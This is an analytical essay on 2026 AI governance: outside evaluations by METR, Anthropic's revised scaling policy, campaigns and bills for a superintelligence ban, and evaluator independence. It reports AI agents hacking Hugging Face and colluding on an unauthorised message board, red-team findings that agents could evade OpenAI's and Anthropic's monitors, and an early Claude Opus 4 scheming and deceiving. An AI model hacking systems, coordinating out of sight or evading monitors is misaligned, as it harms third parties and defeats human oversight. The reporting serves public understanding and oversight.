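METR also investigates failures after they happen. In 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behavior. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, after six days on site.

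OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 of them coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board and together pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. A test that gives one agent one task could easily miss this kind of behaviour.

The investigators' main contribution was an outside account of the agents' reasoning. The explainer *The Hugging Face Incident* draws on records of 1,206 agents. At least twenty of the records show an agent reasoning about whether it should take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to. Without the investigation, the public would have had to rely on whatever OpenAI chose to disclose about its agents, because the damage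 at Hugging Face could not have shown how they reasoned.

This fits METR's hope that an expert body could help people understand a warning shot, but it does not show that tests can predict one. Three people working for six days could also examine only a limited amount, and they arrived after the attack was over.

The clearest changes at OpenAI afterwards were to the system that monitors its agents. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing that system as it stood on 21 July. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that agents could avoid monitoring in several ways, and that when the exercise began OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for success. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. In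 October OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

That is a substantial improvement in a safeguard. The hack gave OpenAI a strong reason to make it even without METR, so it is hard to say how much the outside test contributed.

A similar exercise at Anthropic had a more mixed result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had examined the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without permission. A METR researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, which do much of their planning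 in writing, would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

### What version 3 changed

In the earlier versions of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised to stop training or deploying any model that reached a stated level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, no longer contains that promise in its general form.

The new policy separates measures that Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still says it would delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but it no longer promises to stop if others would overtake it. In return, it offered more openness, with a public safety roadmap, a risk report every three to six months, and outside review of some of those reports.

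Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping the company's model training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

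Chris Painter, who later became METR's president, told the magazine that the risk reports and the roadmap were welcome, but feared that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm. The argument about competitors also has an obvious weakness, because everyone involved in 2023 knew that rivals might not wait, and a promise to stop is worth little if the company withdraws it when stopping becomes expensive. Christiano had asked at the time for independent oversight of changes to Anthropic's policy.

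The escape clause in METR's 2023 proposal would at least have required a company that continued its work because of its rivals to admit that the work was no longer safe. This admission would have been a much more noticeable warning than a passage in a long risk report, although it too would have depended on the company's willingness to make it.

Later events have strengthened Anthropic's argument about unclear tests, since even a team with eleven weeks of access could not say exactly how much research had sped up. They have also made Painter's worry more concrete, because the company may have crossed a threshold in July without announcing it. Outsiders learned of this possibility from a dispute over whether 1.97 counted as less than two.

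The older promises did have some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out through testing that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included filters meant to block such help. Supporters of conditional commitments had wanted something close to this, but Anthropic made the decision based on its own testing and did not have to pause.

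The safeguards also had a serious gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left the filters off in conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The company disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. Even when testing shows that a company needs a safeguard, somebody still has to check that the safeguard is running everywhere it should be.

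### What outside tests have changed

There are few publicly documented cases of outside tests affecting a release. The closest to a veto came in 2025, when Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version because it schemed and deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version that it said had largely overcome the problem. The company published Apollo's advice, but the advice may not have changed its plans, because Anthropic had found related problems itself.

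Government testers have had clearer successes with safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI, the US government's testing institute, had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute also found ways around Anthropic's defences against dangerous requests, so Anthropic redesigned part of those defences.

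Companies were willing to make these changes partly because fixing a security hole protects their customers and hardly delays the product. Holding back a model for months could mean losing revenue and falling behind rivals, and no developer is publicly known to have done so because of an outside evaluator's test. In April 2026 Anthropic did limit access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws, but it acted mainly on its own assessment.

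METR's reviews have had a more modest effect: they have influenced what companies tell the public. METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. That possibility became the central issue later that year.

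METR decided that this evidence was inadequate. It still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate a key field, as did the lack of any public report of the model doing so. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. It expected the same after another review, METR (2026), which assessed Anthropic's claims about the danger of Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work. Better reports could improve later decisions, but neither review gave Anthropic a reason to withdraw the model, since METR thought the risk from automated research was very low.

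Testing may have effects that the public can't see. A company might quietly delay a model after a bad result, and an evaluator bound by confidentiality could not reveal it. Developers may also take more care because they know outsiders will test their models. These possibilities make the short public record weaker evidence against testing, but supporters can't count successes that nobody can confirm.

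METR's assessment at Anthropic might have produced better evidence of whether the company was changing course, because METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A shift towards safety would have been one of the clearest signs that the company was responding to the risk. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

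### From pledges to audits

So far, most outside testing has depended on companies agreeing to it. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence publicly pledged to allow such testing, which makes it more embarrassing for them to refuse all scrutiny. But a company could keep the pledge by allowing a test and ignoring the result.

Illinois has gone further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law signed that July is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI. The audits begin in 2028, and from then on these developers will face outside scrutiny whether or not they invite it.

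Regular audits could catch failures like the one Anthropic disclosed in August, in which it left its weapons filters off for 133 million conversations over eleven months. Auditors could find such a gap without predicting what a superintelligence will do. They would have to look in the right place, but eleven months would give them a reasonable chance.

An annual audit is less suited to rapid progress in AI research. If METR's main estimate is right and the pace continues, each audit will examine a company that has made as much progress since the last one as it used to make in about two years. The first audits may also come too late, because OpenAI predicted in 2026 that it might fully automate its research within 18 months, around the time the Illinois requirement begins.

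The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supported the idea, arguing that legislators should want to read METR's full assessment and find out what else the company knows. A subpoena would not slow AI development by itself, but it would let officials judge the redacted evidence without waiting for the first audit.

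## Whether public campaigning can bring about a halt

Politicians and company leaders have moved much closer to MIRI's position since 2023, though campaigners probably deserve only part of the credit, and no government has agreed to a halt.

### From an open letter to a bill

In March 2023 more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the letter, asked for far more in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement's signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban is close to what MIRI means by a halt.

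*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had come out a month before the statement. In their anniversary review, Yudkowsky and colleagues list admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and recall that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026. MIRI's staff also appeared in debates and films. *The AI Doc*, a documentary that included interviews with two of them, sold around 80,000 tickets in ten days, according to MIRI, which thought this was still well short of a critical mass. At the end of a debate that included Soares, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson declared his support for a treaty to ban superintelligence. By mid-2026 the book was available in seven languages besides English, but the Mandarin edition had not yet appeared.

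Congress paid little attention at first. At a forum in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. On 10 August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). On 3 September, the day OpenAI released its new model, Astra, he announced his bill with Representative Greg Casar. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

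Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the halt MIRI wants could eventually end. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Developers would also have to pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

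Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. It shows that a ban has become an issue in national politics, as MIRI wanted. But Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass, because Republicans control Congress and its members have struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### What voters tell pollsters

The polls look better for campaigners than the votes in Congress do. Two surveys from late September 2026 are detailed enough to compare. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the other, by the AP-NORC research centre.

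| Pollster | Subject of the question | Answers | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Companies building superintelligent AI, defined as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion | 58% opposed | 1,000 registered US voters |
| AP-NORC | The speed at which AI is developing in the United States | 64% too fast, about 25% about right, 8% too slow | 2,140 US adults, margin of error 2.9 points |

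In the first poll, 61% also believed that humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. In the second, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast.

A person can oppose superintelligence without wanting the inspections, research bans and threats of force that an enforced halt would need, and neither poll asked about those. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want it to slow only a little. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Support for a particular bill is better evidence for campaigners, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll showing that about two-thirds of voters backed the bill. But the poll was taken within a week of the bill's announcement, before most people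 could have heard opponents' objections.

These polls also do not show how much voters care. A politician can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues, and many voters did not see AI as a reason to choose either party. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% trusted the Republicans.

### What the American and Chinese governments have accepted

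President Trump has also shifted, though less far and less steadily. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of the largest AI companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

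According to Reuters, Trump told reporters in early November "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements are compatible if by guardrails he means voluntary rules, or rules that cost American companies very little, whereas a halt would cost them a great deal.

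The talks with China have also produced little that would restrain a developer. In September the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that when Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentions it.

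None of this limits how large a model either country may train, lets one country inspect the other's data centres, or obliges anyone to stop. An incident hotline is for reporting something that has already gone wrong, so it falls short of even the small first steps that MIRI's governance team has suggested. But it does give officials a reason to keep talking, and the two governments would need that habit to negotiate anything harder.

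Campaigners may have too little time to bring about a halt. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence could arrive around early 2028 if nobody slows down, and that in many scenarios people can avoid catastrophe only by slowing or pausing development within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommends lobbying Congress or the Trump administration only if an incident roughly ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face occurs within six months, and otherwise pressing the AI companies or California's state government. If Jurkovic is right, a campaign that needs several years to produce a treaty will finish too late, although it could still prepare politicians to act quickly after a disaster.

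### Why opinion moved

AI became much more capable, some systems escaped human control, and the people building AI became more alarmed. Any of these could have changed people's minds without MIRI, though campaigners would like to think that their own work did.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for companies to improve their models more slowly and gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

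Amodei, who heads the company that has moved furthest, says that events persuaded him, and he gives the campaigners no credit. He thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A campaigner could answer that governments need years to negotiate inspections and trace chips, and could have begun in 2023 however weak the models were.

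He is also not asking for a halt, and training would continue throughout his plan. Companies would first give embedded evaluators lasting access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and finally their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legal speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, but he repeated that pausing AI would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

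Some people suspect a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down, and argues that the industry should not regulate itself. A leading company might well gain from rules that stop its rivals from catching up. But the heads of OpenAI and xAI also responded favourably, and OpenAI had less to gain from a slowdown because it was behind. Whatever the executives' motives, their warnings probably influence politicians more than MIRI's do, because executives don't usually call their own product dangerous.

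Warnings also came from less senior staff. On 8 September an AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of building something that could kill everyone, according to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026). By the middle of the month Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to a copy in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026). Some of those must be repeat views, and some readers dismissed the post as marketing. But the count is far higher than any audience figure MIRI has reported for its own work.

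Sanders mostly cited incidents and AI companies' own statements. His Senate office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes AI agents escaping control at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. It also quotes promises by all three companies to stop or pause if they could not keep their models safe. It does not mention MIRI or its book.

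The incidents cannot explain all of the shift, because some of it came before the agents at OpenAI began hacking other companies in July. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cited the 2023 pause letter in a bill to stop the building of AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents the letter alongside remarks from company leaders. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too. In February Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause.

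Most likely, the incidents and the speed of progress did most to alarm people in the summer and autumn, and campaigners influenced what some alarmed politicians proposed. A senator who wants to respond within weeks needs a proposal that somebody has already worked out, and campaigners had been arguing for a pause for three years. They had also warned that AI might escape control, so the incidents made them more credible. But the evidence for this is largely the order of events and what people say influenced them, and an executive or senator may not know, or want to admit, whose argument worked.

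### What would separate the explanations

The September polls were each taken once, after all the main events, so they can't show when opinion moved. Asking the same question every month from mid-2025 could have shown this. A rise after the book appeared that levelled off before July 2026 would point to campaigning, and a jump in July or August would point to the incidents.

Experiments could measure how much the arguments themselves change people's views. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a chapter of the book, an account of the Hugging Face incident or something unrelated, then question everyone again a month later. MIRI reports that people's views changed between surveys taken before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. That is mildly encouraging, but the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the effect may not have lasted.

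Comparing countries would also help. News of faster AI and rogue agents spreads everywhere, but a book mainly reaches people who read its language. If concern grew just as quickly in countries without a translation or an active campaign, campaigning probably explains little of the change. The best evidence on legislation would come from the aides who drafted the bills, who could say which groups they met and whose text they borrowed.

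### A pause with gaps

Even a successful campaign might get the wrong result. Karnofsky, who would have liked the whole world to pause, feared in 2023 that people who campaigned for a full pause would get only part of it. The pause he wanted would cover larger models, the hardware for training them and research into better algorithms, and he thought it might need to last for decades.

If only some countries paused, researchers might move to others. During a ban on large training runs, people might still improve algorithms and stockpile chips, so that progress would be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If the rules were easy to evade, careless developers would overtake the careful ones who obeyed them. People might also decide that the campaigners had "cried wolf".

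The second problem could be large. MIRI's governance team uses an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run after three years would achieve as much as one 27 times larger would have achieved at the start (3 × 3 × 3). A government that capped the size of training runs for those three years would not have stopped progress, and if it then lifted the cap, developers would also gain from larger runs.

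Karnofsky thought a partial pause would probably do good if Congress passed a law stopping training runs beyond the current size, provided that the law had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could show that the risks were limited. He thought this would be true even if enforcement was weak and the law did not limit hardware or algorithms. It would show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. He thought a pause by executive order, which the next president could cancel, would probably do harm. He had very low confidence in both judgements.

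By this standard the bill from Sanders and Casar is one of the better kinds of partial pause. Congress would have to pass it, it covers advanced development in general, and it directs the government to use export controls and diplomacy to stop others from building superintelligence. But the pause would begin in the United States, and MIRI's team expects a pause there alone to gain only months, so the diplomacy would have to work quickly.

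MIRI answers Karnofsky by calling for a complete halt, including a ban on research into better algorithms. That would address his concern if governments could enforce it. But the research ban is probably the least popular part of the treaty, and if legislators removed it, the treaty would become the partial pause that Karnofsky feared.

One reader told Karnofsky that campaigners might not need laws, since a strong enough moral backlash could make it shameful to work on advanced AI, fund it or supply the chips. That stigma could spread across borders without a treaty. But it would discourage the most conscientious people first, which brings back the problem of careless developers taking the lead.

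### Countries that refuse to join

Amodei's main reason for rejecting a pause is that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Many people see this as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate if it expects the other to.

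He imagines two countries. Yours thinks that extinction is 50% likely if it builds superintelligence first and 60% likely if its rival does. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10%. Some scores can show what follows. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a future led by your country is worth 1, one led by the rival is worth 0.5, and a future after neither has rushed is worth 0.75. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. Your country's expected scores are then:

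| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| **You rush** | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If both sides hold back, for example, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 0.75, which gives an expected value of 0.675. If you rush alone, there is a 50% chance of a future worth 1, which gives an expected value of 0.5. You therefore do best by matching your rival, whether it holds back or rushes. With Carlsmith's risks, and the shared future still valued halfway between the other two, this remains true as long as a future led by your rival is worth more than about a ninth of one led by you.

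The result changes if a leader does not believe in the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would score rushing alone at 0.95, well above anything they could get by holding back. Carlsmith accepts that such a leader might rush regardless and would not want an agreement. Campaigning could matter most here, because leaders who are persuaded that the risk is real could come to want the race stopped. A president who calls the danger a hoax in September and accepts some guardrails in November may be starting to believe in the risk, or may only be responding to the news.

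If each government expects the other never to cooperate, both will race, and each will seem to have been right. Amodei's statement that a pause is infeasible could help make it infeasible. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2023 *TIME* article that if a moratorium began in the United States, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. Amodei wants to seek safety agreements with China while keeping export controls on chips, but those controls would make that harder to show.

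MIRI's governance team wants members of an agreement to use their control of the chip supply against countries that stay outside it, then sanctions if that fails, and finally force. This plan is fairly convincing for a country that imports its chips and has no powerful allies. It is much less convincing for a nuclear-armed state that already has many chips, because bombing its data centres could start the kind of war that members most want to avoid. It would not work if the United States or China refused to join, and so far neither has offered to.

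Campaigners can take some encouragement from history. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* describes varied cases in which countries delayed or gave up technologies, including strategically promising ones that seemed almost inevitable at the time. People probably underestimate how often this happens, because technologies that were never deployed are easy to overlook. But the essay does not claim that restraining advanced AI would be easy, or even wise.

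### What restraint could gain and cost

Carlsmith argues for restraint because developers need time to make each new generation of AI safe, even if AI does most of the safety research. He says that opponents who admit slowing down might be necessary for humanity to survive, but refuse ever to do it, are in effect planning to die if it turns out to be necessary. He therefore strongly supports "building the brakes", which means giving governments the ability to stop AI development even though they don't yet know whether they will need it.

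Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about regulation within a country. Governments exist partly to solve problems that private companies won't coordinate to solve, and they already require detailed evidence of safety for nuclear power and commercial flight. He thinks it reasonable to ask at least as much of a company that might kill everyone, and to make it illegal for the company to proceed until a neutral third party agrees that the work is safe.

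International restraint worries him more. An agreement that only stops AI progress is the easiest to design, but people would also want to continue safety research and eventually approve further steps. In the essay's introduction, he warns that international inspectors might be unable to judge whether a new system is safe unless countries share algorithms they would rather keep secret. The arrangement could also give very few people control of AI, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Delay could also leave society facing several years of accumulated progress at once.

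These are good reasons to be careful about the form a halt takes, but how much they matter depends on the risk of going ahead. A worldwide body with power over every large computer would be frightening if the chance of extinction were 1%, but much less worrying if it were 50%. Carlsmith concludes that people should try hard to be able to restrain AI development, and that even a short or limited success could help. He also thinks that, as people learn more, the drawbacks of restraint could outweigh its benefits while a significant risk of losing control remains. He rejects the view that people worried about AI should largely give up technical safety work for campaigning.

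He also worries that a badly judged campaign could provoke a backlash or divide people by party without making anyone safer. The public has not yet divided much, since most Republicans and most Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. But both sponsors of the leading bill are progressives. Ratifying a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so campaigners will need support from many Republicans who do not see a ban as Sanders's idea.

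## What each strategy costs in influence, credibility and independence

Evaluators who work with AI companies depend on those companies for access to evidence that outsiders cannot see. Campaigners for a halt can criticise any company, but they have to argue from public evidence. Each side gives up some influence (the ability to change what a company or government does), some credibility (good reasons for others to believe them) and some independence (the freedom to reach an unwelcome conclusion without losing money, access or a job).

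### What METR accepted in return for access

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings, but it can make METR remove information that falls within certain categories of sensitive material, and Anthropic decides what falls within them. The claim in Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators is therefore only partly true.

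These terms are still better than METR's earlier ones. Companies previously had the right to review and approve some of its reports before publication. For its Frontier Risk Report in early 2026, METR kept control of the final text, but it let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information. If one did, readers might never have learned that it had taken part.

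METR acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It contested relatively few redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader replied that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR stands by its conclusions, and none of these choices amounts to hiding a serious danger. But anyone who wanted to know which company had the weakest safeguards would have learned more from an evaluator that depended less on the companies.

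METR is likely to become more dependent on AI companies. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for regular assessments of whole companies, based partly on information METR would request from them. Testers need a company's cooperation to assess how it uses AI internally, though they can examine its public models without help.

### What redaction did to METR's evidence

A company's right to redact is weaker than a veto, because the evaluator can still publish an alarming conclusion. But the company can remove the evidence for it. When METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

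METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

The published test scores leave the size of the speed-up very uncertain. To understand why most of the team settled on about two, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have drawn a different conclusion, which makes the secrecy a bigger problem. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

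Anthropic co-founder McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

A British House of Commons committee then asked for the unredacted report. On 4 December White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused for much the same reasons, while accepting that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that reasons for keeping information from the public don't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

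Byrne has the better argument. If the danger is that rivals would learn Anthropic's methods, giving the report to a committee that kept it confidential would be far less risky than publishing it. Anthropic has already shown the evidence to METR on similar grounds.

METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Without this right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. But METR takes a risk whenever it uses the right, and has warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

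Full publication would not make every result easy to check either. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, and that others may need a model's weights to repeat a test. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a law guaranteed access, evaluators could object to a redaction without risking their position.

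### Money, free computing and job offers

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, a large sum for an organisation that takes no money from AI companies. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate.

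Apollo Research, which also tests models for AI companies, argues instead in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries. Financial auditors, for example, charge the companies they audit. Fees would let evaluators grow with demand, without waiting for donors. But a company that pays for an evaluation can hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

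METR does not take cash from AI companies, but they give it free tokens, the units of text that models process and that companies charge for. METR uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. SE Gyges argues that an evaluator which accepts tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent, because tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. Tokens are less tempting than cash because METR could not spend them on salaries. Still, if the companies stopped providing them, METR would have to pay for computing or do less research.

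Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was still part of it, and also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that this money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof. This is the weaker part of the critique, since a funder two steps away would struggle to influence METR's conclusions about Anthropic.

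Gyges's stronger criticism of METR concerns its staff's social ties. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

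One member of METR's team for the November assessment had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work. This was a reasonable precaution, but it cannot remove the wider problem. The people best able to evaluate an advanced model are often the people AI companies most want to hire, and an evaluator who would like such a job has a reason not to offend a potential employer.

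METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) applies its confidentiality levels to information about METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies, as well as about unreleased models. Some information that would help outsiders judge METR's independence could therefore be confidential.

MIRI does not need a company's permission to do its work, so it has no comparable reason to avoid offending one. It does need donors who believe in the campaign, and they may lose patience if years pass without a treaty. MIRI is also a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which restricts lobbying. When it announced its new strategy, MIRI said the restriction somewhat limited its policy work, and that it cooperated with organisations that were freer to lobby.

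### Testers who answer to politicians

A government tester doesn't need a company's money, but can lose the job when politicians change their minds. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes how the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025 and shifted its emphasis from safety to innovation. In 2026 the administration pushed out the institute's director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July.

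According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, so Fall's departure is weaker evidence of a political dispute than the removal of Burns. Still, the institute had lost three leaders in about a year. Arvind Raman had become director of its parent body, NIST, only on 30 June, and he also had to run the institute until the department found a replacement.

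People who understand how advanced models work often learned it at an AI company. If officials dismiss someone for that experience, they may protect the institute from one company's influence, but they also make it harder to find a capable director. Companies may also be less open with an institute if they cannot predict who will run it in three months or what the next director will want.

In return, government testers work close to officials who can restrict AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models, citing national security. METR cannot give such an order, and neither can CAISI's testers by themselves. Their political superiors decide, and can ignore a test or act without one.

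### What a board member can say

Christiano gave up some of his freedom to join the OpenAI Foundation's board. The clearest documented loss is the work he has had to stop doing at CAISI.

He can still speak publicly about the danger. Two months after joining, he gave his coin-flip warning in Toronto, and few campaigners have said anything more alarming about so short a period.

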